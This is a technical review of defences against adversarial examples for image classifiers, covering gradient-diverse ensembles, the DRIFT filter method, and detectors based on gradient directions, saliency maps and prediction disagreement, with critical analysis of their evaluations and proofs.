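The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for ensembles that average the probabilities from ResNet-20 networks, with a maximum-norm attack budget of 0.01. The original figures for GAL and Dverge are self-reported. Yu and colleagues retrained TRS with its published code because no trained models were available. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's standard set of attacks. The last column is the version of MORA that tries each wrong label in turn.

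| Ensemble | Original figure | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL, 3 members | 19.48% | 8.13% | 0.85% | 0.51% |
| GAL, 5 members | 41.38% | 37.59% | 23.90% | 16.05% |
| GAL, 8 members | 56.31% | 53.39% | 37.46% | 27.44% |
| TRS, 3 members | 19.71% | 14.01% | 8.46% | 7.60% |
| TRS, 8 members | 23.64% | 18.02% | 16.51% | 15.64% |
| Dverge, 3 members | 47.42% | 44.49% | 30.58% | 25.26% |
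| Dverge, 8 members | 59.63% | 59.13% | 56.71% | 55.57% |

The original accuracy figure for the eight-member GAL ensemble was about twice its accuracy under MORA. Running PGD for more steps wouldn't have revealed this gap, since 500 steps lowered the figure by only three points. The eight-member Dverge ensemble was the most robust, and Dverge is the only method in the table that doesn't penalise gradient similarity. At a budget of 0.02, most of the ensembles Yu and colleagues tested had an accuracy at or near zero.

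The TRS rows are weaker evidence about the original method. The retrained three-member ensemble classified 70.02% of clean pictures correctly and 14.01% under PGD, while *TRS* reports 50.5% for 50-step PGD with the same budget. A gap this large suggests the retrained models differ from the originals in some important way, so it is unclear how the originals would have performed against MORA.

Averaging logits instead of probabilities helps separate the two causes, because it removes the flattening inside each member. For three-member ensembles, the gap between the starting figure and MORA shrank from 22.2 to 1.5 percentage points for Dverge and from 12.1 to 1.2 for TRS. For GAL with eight members, it fell only from 28.9 to 25.4. One possible explanation is that GAL rewards opposite gradients, which cancel in the sum, whereas the TRS penalty is lowest for perpendicular gradients, which don't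 cancel. Yu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Four filters in front of one classifier

Training several large networks is expensive. *DRIFT*, a paper by Guesmi and Shafique at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, keeps one trained classifier frozen and places small trainable filters in front of it. Each filter returns an image of the same size:

f(x) = x + Conv₂(ReLU(Conv₁(x))).

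Conv₁ turns the three colour channels into 16, and Conv₂ turns them back into three. Both use 3-by-3 windows, so each filter, made up of both layers, has only 864 weights, excluding biases. The defence has four filters and picks one at random each time it processes an image.

The training loss has four parts:

- Cross-entropy, averaged over the filters, keeps the predictions on clean pictures correct.
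- Jacobian separation compares the filters without the classifier. It draws a random direction v in the space of filtered images, works out which change to the input each filter links to v, and penalises the squared cosine between the results for each pair of filters.
- Logit separation includes the classifier. It draws random weights for the class scores, computes the input gradient of the weighted sum through each filter, and penalises the squared cosines between these gradients. It also compares each filter with the unfiltered classifier.
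- Adversarial training runs PGD on the unfiltered classifier and trains whichever filter has the highest loss on the resulting image.

Cross-entropy and adversarial training have a weight of 1, and the two separation terms have a weight of 0.5 each.

Guesmi and Shafique call the squared cosine "gradient consensus" and say that the design keeps each filter from changing the picture much. This conflicts with lowering the consensus. A filter that changes nothing maps v to itself, so two filters that change little give results with a cosine close to 1. To make the results perpendicular, at least one filter has to turn v by 45 degrees or more, which takes a correction at least about 71% as long as v. *DRIFT* doesn't report cosines for the trained filters, so we don't know how far the consensus fell.

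### A squared cosine in the lemma

*DRIFT* justifies the penalty with a lemma about transfer. Let p be the probability that an attack built with filter i succeeds when the defence uses filter j. The lemma states that

p ≤ C · ε · G · cos²(g_i, g_j),

where G is the largest gradient length and C depends on the smoothness of the models and on how close the picture is to being misclassified.

The proof sketch starts with the same first-order estimate as the transfer rule, in which the attack's effect is proportional to the cosine. It then gets the squared cosine in the bound by "normalizing and squaring the cosine similarity". Nothing in the sketch justifies this step, which makes the bound much stronger. At a cosine of 0.1, the first-order effect is a tenth of a direct attack's effect, but the bound is a hundredth of its value for parallel gradients.

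A linear classifier is a counterexample to the squared version. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.1, the gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.1 with g_i, and the attacker takes a step of Euclidean length 1.1 along g_i. The lead falls by 0.11, so the label flips and p is 1. A bound proportional to the cosine holds with C = 10, since 10 × 1.1 × 0.1 = 1.1. With the same C, the squared bound is 0.11, which is below p.

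A larger C would fix this example but not the lemma. For a lead of m, the squared bound requires a C of about 1/(m · cos), which grows without limit as the cosine approaches zero. No single value works, because C isn't supposed to depend on the cosine.

The lemma fails in another way under the maximum-norm budget it assumes. The gradients g_i = (1, 2) and g_j = (2, −1) are perpendicular, so the bound is zero. But FGSM on the first pipeline raises both pixel values by ε, which raises the second pipeline's loss by 2ε − ε = ε, a third of what a direct attack achieves. If the second pipeline was close to a mistake, this is enough to fool it.

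The sketch supports a weaker claim, that for a small Euclidean step the transferred effect is at most proportional to the absolute value of the cosine, plus a curvature term. The *TRS* upper bound includes such a term, but DRIFT's lemma omits it. DRIFT's main theorem averages the lemma over pairs of filters, so it has the same problem. If the average squared cosine is 0.01, the average absolute cosine can be 0.1, in which case the justified limit on the first-order effect is ten times larger than the stated one.

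The error doesn't invalidate the training method. The squared cosine is still a reasonable penalty because it is zero exactly when the cosine is zero, even if it isn't a correct measure of transfer. Any evidence that the filters work has to come from the experiments.

### How well DRIFT holds up

Guesmi and Shafique tested DRIFT on ImageNet with a maximum-norm budget of 4/255. With a ResNet-v2 classifier, accuracy on clean images was 84.66%. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the filters, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 74.30%, and VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients from nearby images to steady its steps, reduced it to 53.44%.

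An attacker who knows about the defense has to account for the random choice of filter, usually with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws at each attack step. The attacker can also use BPDA, which replaces the gradient of an operation that is hard to differentiate with a simple substitute. For DRIFT, the substitute treats each filter as if it did nothing.

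| Attacker's knowledge and method, ResNet-v2 | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the filters | 76.19% | 74.30% |
| Aware, EOT | 53.78% | 50.12% |
| Aware, BPDA and EOT | 60.19% | 58.73% |

The paper emphasizes the BPDA results, although EOT alone lowers accuracy more. This makes sense because the filters are differentiable, so BPDA replaces a correct gradient with a worse one. DRIFT's robust accuracy on ResNet-v2 is therefore at most 50.12%.

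The separation terms matter only against an attacker who knows about the filters. Without them, accuracy under unaware PGD was 75.66%, about the same as with them, but an adaptive attack reduced it to 3.70%. Accuracy under the adaptive attack rose to 39.80% with Jacobian separation alone, 47.61% with logit separation alone, and 53.78% with both. Divergence may have made the images harder to attack, or it may have made the averaged gradient harder to estimate, which is the problem Yu and colleagues found in ensembles.

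Guesmi and Shafique's tests suggest that estimation has a large effect on the measured accuracy. The adaptive attacks average five draws per step. With a ViT-B/16 vision transformer at 4/255, accuracy fell from 57.62% with 5 draws to 44.39% with 10 and 38.57% with 20. At 8/255, it fell from 37.51% with 5 draws to 18.47% with 20.

An attacker shouldn't need random draws, since there are only four filters. Five draws cover about three different filters on average and often count one of them twice. Running each filter once gives the exact average with four backward passes, fewer than the main tests used. *DRIFT* doesn't report this attack.

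An attack on a single filter may also be stronger than the reported adaptive attack. In a separate test on ResNet-v2, Guesmi and Shafique built PGD images with one filter and classified them with another. Accuracy ranged from 57.67% to 65.61% and averaged 60.2%. They left out the case where both filters are the same, which happens a quarter of the time if the choice is uniform. If accuracy in that case were 10%, overall accuracy would be 47.6%, below the 53.78% for PGD with EOT.

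The comparison is uncertain because the test set seems very small. All twelve accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 189 pictures. With a test set of that size, an accuracy of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points.

*DRIFT* also checks for gradient masking by comparing the computed gradient with the actual change in loss along random directions of length 1. It treats median mismatches of 0.005 to 0.008 as small. But the median gradient length was 1.67, and a standard ViT-B/16 input has 150,528 pixel values, so the slope along a random direction is typically about 0.004 (1.67/√150,528). The mismatch is at least as large as this slope, so the check can't show that the gradients are accurate.

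No outside group seems to have published an evaluation of DRIFT. Until one does, its adaptive accuracies are best treated as upper limits.

### The cost to a gradient detector

Training models so that their gradients diverge helps a defender who compares the models' labels, as long as attacks transfer less between them. In DRIFT's ResNet-v2 test, pictures that the system normally classified correctly were attacked using one filter, and about 71% of them were still classified correctly with a second filter. Running two filters on each picture would therefore expose many of those attacks. The standard version of DRIFT runs only one filter per picture, so it has no second label to compare.

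The same training removes the baseline for the gradient test, which is the cosine between models' gradients on clean pictures. With a pairwise cosine of 0.26, one model's gradient has a cosine of about 0.39 with the average of four others. If training reduces the pairwise cosine to 0.02, that figure drops to 0.04, and an attack that would have lowered it from 0.39 to 0.2 has almost nothing to lower. Kariyappa and Qureshi plotted the coherence of their ensembles for three architectures, and it was lower after training with GAL in all three.

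The reference also becomes less reliable. A defender can check the shared direction of ten reference models by splitting them in half, but the same drop in pairwise cosine lowers the expected cosine between the halves from 0.64 to 0.09. The defender would then have to discard nearly every picture. At GAL's theoretical minimum, if the gradients are equally long, each model's gradient is exactly opposite to the average of the others, so their cosine is −1 on every clean picture.

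A low cosine on clean images would not prevent detection if attacks raised the cosine instead of lowering it. GAL's loss pushes gradients apart only on training images and noisy copies of them, not on attacked images. If cosines on clean images stayed in a narrow band around zero, a value of 0.2 could clearly indicate an attack. Testing this would require measuring the same ensemble on clean and attacked images, and nobody seems to have published such measurements.

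The smoothness term in TRS makes such a signal less likely. If an attack can change a gradient by at most 10% of its length, it can turn the gradient by at most about 6 degrees. The cosine between the tested model's gradient and the reference model's gradient then stays close to its clean value, even if the attack changes the predicted labels. Smoothness limits transfer by limiting how far gradients turn, which is the only information the gradient test could add to the predictions.

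Kariyappa and Qureshi also suggest applying GAL, without cross-entropy, only to pictures unlike the training data, so that the members agree on normal pictures and disagree on strange ones. This would preserve the clean baseline, but they didn't test it. An adversarial picture is at most ε away from a normal one, so the gradients would have to go from similar to dissimilar within that distance. That takes strong curvature, which also makes it easier for attacks to transfer between models whose gradients look dissimilar.

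## Detectors that compare gradient directions within one classifier

Separately trained models have dissimilar gradients even on clean images, and training them to diverge makes their gradients even less similar. A detector can avoid this source of noise by taking all its gradients from one network. It can compare the gradients for different classes, or the gradients at the image and at nearby images. Tests of several such detectors provide the closest available evidence on whether attacks leave a trace in gradient directions.

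Some comparisons that work within one network would not work between two. Input gradients from different models can be compared directly because both models receive the same pixels. But hidden features and weights have no common axes, so the fifth feature in one network generally has no connection with the fifth in another.

### Adversarial gradient directions

The detector in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* takes small attack steps of its own and measures how the network's features respond. For a picture x and a class c, it computes

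Δf = f(x + ε₀ · sign(∇J(x, c))) − f(x),

where f is the output of one layer and ε₀ is 0.0013, about a third of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The step raises the loss for class c, so it pushes the picture away from that class. The direction of Δf is the "adversarial gradient direction". It depends on the input gradient but isn't the same thing. To first order, Δf = ε₀ · D · sign(∇J), where the matrix D holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels.

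The detector finds this direction for three pictures: the one under test, a copy of it with weak random noise added, and a clean picture from a reference collection. The clean picture is the tested picture's nearest neighbour, measured by the network's features, within the class that the network predicts for the tested picture. Comparing the three directions in pairs gives three similarity scores. In the experiments, the detector repeats this for the four most probable classes and for two layers, the last hidden layer and the logits, so each picture yields 24 numbers. A random forest of 30 decision trees, trained on clean and attacked pictures, then classifies the picture from these numbers.

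Adding noise to a clean picture hardly changes its gradient direction, and a neighbour from the same class has a similar direction. Adding noise to an attacked picture changes the direction a good deal, and the neighbour's direction differs because the neighbour really belongs to the class that the network wrongly predicted for the attacked picture. The difference from the neighbour is smallest in the gradient for the predicted class, since the attack fitted the picture to that class, so comparing gradients for more classes helps. On CIFAR-10, the ROC AUC rose from 94.1% with one class to 99.8% with four.

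The table gives the AUC (in %) when the attacker doesn't know about the detector and the detector has been trained on the same kind of attack. The boundary attack uses only the network's predicted labels, and ADef bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values one by one.

| Network and data | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary | ADef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.7 |
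| GoogleNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.0 | 98.1 | 99.1 |

A detector trained only on FGSM still had an AUC above 90% on the other attacks, except Carlini–Wagner on DenseNet-121, where it was 83.7%. A simpler score, which adds random noise and measures only how far the features move, had an AUC of 50% to 69% on the two ImageNet networks. The direction of the response therefore seems much more informative than its size, though the simpler score also lacks the trained forest and the attack steps. The paper reports no detection rates at low false-positive rates.

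The results are far worse against an attacker who knows the detector. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the attacker used PGD to try to flip the label and raise all the similarity scores at once, changing each pixel value by up to a tenth of its range. The AUC fell to between 62.5% and 64.1% with four classes, and between 53.3% and 60.8% with one. Using a random forest gave little protection, because the attacker can make the forest's inputs look clean without differentiating the forest.

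This attack fooled the classifier on only 53.5% to 60.3% of pictures in the four-class test, which the paper presents as a success. Ordinary PGD with such a large budget usually fools an undefended ImageNet network almost every time. This low rate suggests that the combined attack was poorly optimised. If so, a better one could lower the AUC further.

If the second direction came from another model, the hidden-layer scores would be meaningless because the two models' features have different axes. The logit scores would still make sense because both models have the same classes. A defender could also step along one model's gradient and measure how much the other model's logits change, which would test transfer on each image.

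A defender could adapt the noise comparison to several models by comparing each model's gradient before and after adding noise, then looking for pictures on which only the tested model's gradient is unstable. This avoids comparing gradient directions between models, so their disagreement on clean pictures wouldn't matter.

### One gradient for each class

Geometric gradient analysis compares gradients at a single picture. In 2021, Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, computed one saliency map for each class i, the sign of the loss gradient with i as the label:

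s_i = sign(∇J(x, i)).

The detector arranges the cosines between all these maps in a matrix. Ten classes give 45 pairs, of which nine include the predicted class and 36 consist of two classes that the network did not predict. For each of the two groups, the detector computes the mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and energy (usually a sum of squares). These ten numbers go to LODA, a standard outlier detector, which trains only on clean images that the network classifies correctly.

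Schwinn and colleagues first tried using only the predicted class, which worked much less well than comparing several classes. If a picture lies at a local minimum of the loss for the predicted class, stepping against the gradient from any nearby point should lead roughly back towards the picture. They checked this with 1,000 noisy copies of each picture. The check partly separated correct from incorrect predictions on MNIST, but it didn't scale to CIFAR-10, and adaptive attacks evaded it.

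### Why an attack changes the matrix

On a clean picture, the gradient maps of the rejected classes tend to point the same way, and the map of the predicted class points the opposite way. Much of this pattern follows from the softmax function, which makes the loss gradient for each label equal to the probability-weighted average of all the score gradients, which is the same for every label, minus that label's own score gradient. If the network is nearly certain of class k, the average is almost equal to ∇s_k, where s now stands for a class score, so every rejected class i has a loss gradient close to ∇s_k − ∇s_i. These gradients all share the term ∇s_k, the direction that raises the score of the predicted class.

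For example, a network might have ten classes whose score gradients are perpendicular and equally long. If it is nearly certain of one class and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others, the loss gradients for any two rejected classes have a cosine of 0.50, and the loss gradient for the predicted class has a cosine of −0.75 with each of them. Using only the signs of the gradients would typically bring these values closer to zero but keep the pattern.

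An attack can disturb the pattern in two ways. The first is to stop at the decision boundary, where the network gives a probability of one half to each of two classes. In the example, the average cosine between rejected classes then falls from 0.50 to 0.26, and the average between the predicted class and the others rises from −0.75 to −0.11. The score gradients haven't changed, so the whole effect comes from the probabilities, which the defender already has from the forward pass.

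The second way requires the score gradients themselves to change. If the attacked picture is deep inside the wrong class, the probabilities are as certain as on a clean picture. But if the score gradient of the predicted class shrinks to half the length of the others, the cosine between rejected classes falls from 0.50 to 0.20. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that clean pictures lie along strongly curved directions specific to each class, that the gradients follow these directions, and that attacked pictures stray from them.

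### What the matrix detects

Two attacks in their experiments roughly match these two cases. PGD ran for 70 steps away from the original class, which produces very confident errors. The B&B attack looks for errors at the decision boundary. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each method detected at a false-positive rate of 5%. "Low confidence" flags pictures whose highest class probability is low. The Mahalanobis method compares hidden features with their usual distribution for each class, and its detector is trained on attacked pictures.

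| Data and attack | Low confidence | Mahalanobis | Gradient matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 3.3% | 12.4% | 98.9% |
| MNIST, B&B | 99.9% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.0% | 85.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, B&B | 97.5% | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 0.0% | 81.9% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100, B&B | 80.7% | 52.1% | 98.1% |

On CIFAR-10, checking for low confidence detected more of the boundary attacks than the gradient matrix did, and it needed no backward pass. The PGD results are better evidence that gradients help, but the confidence check can't flag images for unusually high confidence. Checking for an unusually large gap between the top two logits might catch many of the same PGD images. Rounding might also contribute to the signal, because the loss gradient for a class with a probability very close to 1 can point in the wrong direction. This problem affects only the pairs that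 include the predicted class.

The detector also flags pictures that nobody attacked. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 84.5% of the rotated pictures that the network got wrong and 84.2% of pictures from outside the training classes. This is useful for spotting predictions that can't be trusted, but a flagged picture hasn't necessarily been tampered with.

The gradients for most classes can be skipped, which saves a lot of computation when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, the AUC over all the kinds of bad input was 98.0% with all 100 classes and 97.7% with only the five most probable ones.

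Schwinn and colleagues also tried attacks designed to evade the detector. It still caught at least 90% of the images produced by targeted attacks, which push an image towards a chosen class. A more direct attack added the average cosine between rejected classes to PGD's objective. To differentiate the cosines, they had to replace ReLU with a smooth substitute, because ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

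This attack lowered the detection rate to about 70%, but it fooled the classifier on only 5.6% of MNIST pictures, 13.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 8.6% of CIFAR-100 pictures. Only 1.6%, 4.1% and 2.4% of all pictures both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. These rates may be low mainly because the attack was weak. Ordinary PGD fooled the same classifiers every time, so an attacker could start with its images and then adjust them until their cosines pass the detector, while keeping the wrong label. Schwinn and colleagues found that the average cosine varies smoothly around an example picture, so such an attack should be able to optimize it.

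### The same matrix between two models

The matrix would also apply to two models, in a weakened form. Each entry would compare model A's gradient for class i with model B's gradient for class j. The diagonal would contain the common-label cosines of the basic cross-model test, whereas within one model it is always ones and gives the defender no information.

In the idealised ten-class example, suppose both models are nearly certain of the same class, their score gradients for the same class have a cosine of ρ, and those for different classes are perpendicular. Every entry in the matrix is then ρ times its single-model value. With ρ = 0.26, the pattern remains but is about a quarter as strong. The cosine between two rejected classes drops from 0.50 to 0.13, and the cosine between the predicted class and a rejected one goes from −0.75 to −0.19.

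The full matrix might still be more useful than a single common-label cosine. Since ρ multiplies every entry, a defender could divide the off-diagonal entries by the average of the diagonal. This would remove much of the variation from picture to picture in how well two models agree, which is a major source of false alarms in the basic test. But dividing by a small, noisy number also adds noise, and the idealised example is too simple to predict whether the defender would gain overall.

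### Gradients of the weights

Some detectors use the gradient with respect to the network's weights instead of the input gradient.

*Gradient Similarity* compares the weight gradient of a test picture with those of training pictures. It is based on influence functions, which estimate how leaving out one training example would change the loss on a test example. The weight gradient of a clean picture usually points in nearly the same direction as that of at least one training picture, while the closest match for an attacked picture is usually less similar. A logistic regression on the cosines between a test example's gradient and those of a fixed set of training examples had an AUC of at least 99% on MNIST, on two classes of CIFAR-10 and on Android malware, when the attacker didn't know about the detector.

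The paper tests a simpler detector against informed attackers. It sets one threshold on the highest cosine similarity between the input's weight gradient and that of any training picture, and another on the length of the input's gradient. The attacker picks a training picture and alters the input until its weight gradient is short and points the same way as that picture's. Against this attack, the detector's AUC was 87% to 96% on MNIST but only 50% to 59% on the two CIFAR-10 classes. The MNIST result therefore doesn't seem to extend even to small colour photographs.

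A defender can't directly compare two models' weight gradients, even if the models have the same architecture, because their neurons don't correspond. But the defender could test whether both models associate the test picture with the same training examples. For each model, the defender would compute the cosines between the test picture's gradient and the gradients of a shared set of, say, a hundred training pictures, then check whether the same training pictures have the highest cosines in both models.

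*GradID* (2025) estimates the intrinsic dimension of a set of gradients, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe the region where they lie. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, fills three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of two. To test a picture, the method adds the picture's gradient to a set of gradients from clean pictures and estimates the dimension again. It flags the picture if the new estimate falls below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the values for clean pictures.

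On CIFAR-10, the method detected all of the PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks, 96.4% of FGSM attacks, and 92.7% of DeepFool attacks, which aim to move the image just across the nearest decision boundary. On COCO photographs, detection rates ranged from 85.4% to 95.3%. *GradID* gives no false-positive rates for these tests, but the thresholds imply a rate of about 20%. It leaves adaptive attacks to future work.

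There is a more basic difficulty with the label. The experiments use only the final layer, where the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight from feature j to class c is

(p_c − 1[c = y]) · h_j.

Here h_j is the value of the feature, and 1[c = y] is 1 for the label y and 0 for every other class. This gradient takes only a forward pass to compute, and its length depends strongly on the probability the network gives to y. *GradID* defines the gradients of attacked pictures using their true labels, and its single-picture algorithm takes a label as input.

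If that label is the true one, most of the detection could come from recognising that the classifier's answer is wrong. The factor for the correct class is −0.01 for a clean picture whose correct label has a probability of 0.99, and −0.99 for a successfully attacked picture whose correct label has a probability of 0.01. If their features are similar in size, the attacked picture's gradient is about 99 times as long. A defender who knew the true label wouldn't need a detector, and with the predicted label, the difference in length could largely disappear and the reported rates wouldn't apply.

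The intrinsic dimension is a single number for each model, so a defender could compare it between models without matching their weights. This comparison would not show whether the models' gradients point in the same direction.

### Gradient length

The length of a gradient can reveal an attack too, but whether the gradient gets longer or shorter depends on where the attack ends. On the two CIFAR-10 classes in *Gradient Similarity*, every DeepFool image had a longer weight gradient than its original, as did 93% of images from an iterative attack that stops when the label flips. The share was only 21% for FGSM and 2% for BIM-B, which continues after the flip.

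The factor 1 − p_y scales the gradients for both weights and pixels, and can make them longer or shorter. If the classifier gives a clean picture's predicted class a probability of 0.99, an attack that stops at 0.6 makes the factor 40 times larger, and one that continues to 0.9999 makes it 100 times smaller. A detector that flags only long gradients would miss the second attack.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, found a use for unusually short input gradients. They study membership inference, which means working out whether a particular picture was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident on pictures they trained on, and auditors use this to check for copyright or privacy violations. Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can run an adversarial attack in reverse, altering a picture from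 outside the training data so that the model becomes extremely confident in its correct label. On CIFAR-10, changes of at most 4/255 raised the equal error rate of a membership test to 87.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

As the manipulation proceeds, the input gradient gets shorter and shorter. Gao and colleagues therefore flag a picture as manipulated if

‖∇J(x, y)‖ ≤ τ,

where τ is a threshold. In their plots, this separated manipulated pictures from real training pictures better than the Mahalanobis method or another detector based on hidden features, since the two groups' features overlapped almost completely.

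To second order, a small step that moves every pixel value against the sign of the gradient g shortens the gradient when gᵀH sign(g) is positive, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. This always holds for a two-class linear model, because the step shrinks the factor 1 − p_y that multiplies the model's fixed weights. For such a model, the gradient's length gives no information beyond the confidence.

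Gao and colleagues report that, in real networks, confidence alone does not explain why adversarial images have shorter gradients. When they compared images within the same confidence range, the adversarial ones still had shorter gradients than the clean ones. A cross-model test needs a similar experiment, in which clean and adversarial images have matching predictions. The strength of this evidence depends on the width of the ranges, though. As the probability p_y rises from 0.99 to 0.99999, the factor 1 − p_y drops a thousandfold, so a broad top range could hide a large difference in confidence.

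Their rule is hard to use against ordinary attacks because a defender has only the prediction, not the correct label that an auditor receives with the picture. The rule also compares manipulated pictures with training pictures, so its threshold may not suit new pictures.

Using other models would help with a different weakness of gradient length as a signal. An unmanipulated picture can have a short gradient because it is easy to classify, but it will often be easy for the other models too. Dividing by their gradient length, as the norm ratio in the basic test does, would remove part of this effect. A gradient that is short only in the tested model is more suspicious than one that is short in all the models.

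### Learning from several saliency maps

A detector can learn from whole saliency maps instead of using an angle or a length chosen in advance. *ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses five kinds of map, including Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the picture. It trains a small network for each combination of map and class, and flags a picture if any network for the predicted class classifies its map as abnormal. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it detected at least 98% of attacks by an uninformed attacker, with false-positive rates between 0.6% and 1.1%. However, some of the attacks were very strong, and two had a budget of 0.3 even on CIFAR-10, almost ten times the common limit of 8/255.

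Vardhan and colleagues also tried the plain input gradient for *ExAD* but dropped it because its performance was "unacceptable". Wang and colleagues' detector, X-Ensemble, does use it, along with three other maps and the picture itself. A separate network is trained on each of these five inputs, and a random forest combines the results. On CIFAR-10, the network trained only on the plain gradient had an AUC between 0.88 and 0.99, depending on the attack. The two findings may be compatible, since *ExAD* aimed for very few false alarms, and a detector with an AUC of 0.9 can have a poor detection rate when so few are allowed. The network trained only on the picture did at least as well as the plain-gradient one on most of the maximum-norm attacks, so gradients aren't always necessary to recognise a familiar attack.

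Using several kinds of map makes evasion harder, but the tests don't show how much harder it would be for a well-designed attack on the classifier and all the maps together. When Vardhan and colleagues altered attacked images so that one chosen map looked normal, the full set of detectors caught between 88.6% and 99.7% of them. Maps computed in similar ways failed together. When the chosen map was layer-wise relevance propagation, the guided-backpropagation detector caught only 17.8% of the images. Vardhan and colleagues also tried to fool all five maps at once, but the optimisation made little progress and often ran out of memory. Wang and colleagues attacked one of their networks at a time, without also trying to keep the classifier fooled. Between 26% and 45% of the images got past the forest, but only about a tenth of those still fooled the classifier.

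Pixel-level saliency maps would be easy to adapt to a cross-model detector, which could take one map from each model as input and learn which differences indicate an adversarial image. It would have to be trained for a particular pair of models, since separately trained networks differ in which pixels they respond to.

X-Ensemble's results on transferred attacks suggest that such differences may exist. The plain-gradient AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.99 for untargeted PGD and 0.90 for untargeted Carlini–Wagner when the attacks were built directly on the target network. It fell to 0.76 and 0.71 for attacks that were built on a surrogate but still fooled the target, perhaps because an attack is most visible in the network whose gradients the attacker followed. If so, an attack on one member of an ensemble might make that member's map look abnormal while the others look fairly normal, even when the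 attack fools them all. But Wang and colleagues trained the detector on attacks against the target, so the AUC may have fallen only because the transferred attacks differed from the training examples. An attacker who follows the gradient of the whole ensemble might also make every member's map look similarly abnormal, which would remove the difference between them.

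## Comparing predictions across models instead of gradients

A defender has to run each model and get its prediction before computing its gradient. Comparing the predictions takes about half the compute of comparing gradients, and for linear models the two tests detect the same thing. The gradient test is therefore worth running only if it catches attacks that comparing predictions misses.

Comparing models' predictions takes less compute than comparing their gradients. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) calls this approach "prediction inconsistency". It measures how much several models disagree about an image, since one adversarial image may not fool them all. A recent version, in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2025), measures an auxiliary model's confidence in the primary model's label. If the two models differ in architecture or training,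 this confidence tends to be high on clean images and low on attacked ones.

### Ensembles trained to disagree on noise

Alexander Bagnall and colleagues built a detector from five networks in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*. They trained the networks together with the loss

J = −(1/N) Σ_n log p_y^n(x) + λ · mean_(n<m) Σ_c p_c^n(x̃) · p_c^m(x̃).

Here N is the number of members, p_c^n is the probability that member n gives to class c, x̃ is a copy of the picture x with random noise added, and λ weights the second term. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The sum over c in the second term is the chance that two members would draw the same class if each drew from its own probabilities. Training therefore favours members that are right on clean pictures and disagree on noisy ones, even when this makes some of them wrong.

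The detector uses rank voting. Each member gives rank 0 to its most likely class, 1 to the next and so on. The detector adds up the ranks for each class and flags the picture if the smallest sum is above a threshold, which was 2 for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-10. If three members put "3" first and two put it second, the sum for "3" is 2 and the digit passes. If those two put it third instead, the sum is 4 and every other class has a sum of at least 3, so the detector flags the digit. The CIFAR-10 threshold is much looser. A picture can pass even if all five members have different first choices, as long as they all put the same class second.

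The table shows the share of images the detector flagged. In the rows from FGSM through the first Carlini–Wagner row, the attacker knew all the weights but tried only to change the ensemble's prediction, not to avoid detection.

| Pictures | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| Random noise | 30.4% | 39.2% |
| FGSM | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.7% | 48.8% |
| DeepFool | 45.0% | 42.6% |
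| Carlini–Wagner, built on the ensemble | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, unaware of the defence | 3.4% | 6.4% |

The most troubling result is in the last row. An attacker who was unaware of the defence, and who presumably built the images on an undefended network, reduced the ensemble's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 81.6% to 48.4%. The ensemble misclassified half of the images that passed the detector. The detector flagged these attacks barely more often than clean images, and flagged harmless noise six times as often. This is probably because an attack that transfers to most of the members causes them to make the same mistake, which leaves little disagreement to detect.

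### A classifier and a triplet network

Choosing a second model that works differently can also make shared mistakes less likely. Adam and colleagues paired LeNet, their digit classifier, with a triplet network. This network trains on three pictures at a time, two from the same class and one from another, and learns to place the matching pair closer together in its feature space than the mismatched pair. To classify a new digit, the network compares it with 50 random training pictures from each class, averages the similarities by class and turns the averages into probabilities with softmax.

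If k is the classifier's most likely class, the detector computes

Δ = |p_classifier(k) − p_triplet(k)|

and flags the picture if Δ is at least 0.4. For example, if LeNet gives "3" a probability of 0.95 and the triplet network gives it 0.50, the gap is 0.45 and the detector flags the picture. But if LeNet gives its top class only 0.39, the picture passes even when the triplet network rules that class out completely. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips could therefore slip through if LeNet spreads its probability over several classes.

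To get past the detector, an attack usually has to make both models predict the same wrong label. Of the FGSM images built on LeNet, 1,060 fooled the triplet network, but the detector missed only 70 because the models' wrong labels usually differed.

The two models gave the same label to 91.1% of clean digits. The detector wrongly flagged between 9% and 10% of all clean digits, which is a high false-positive rate for such an easy task. Adam and colleagues don't consider this rate a major concern, but the weaker model, the triplet network, limits how well the detector can do. LeNet was right on 99.0% of clean digits, and both models were right on only 90.8%, so the triplet network's accuracy was at most about 92%.

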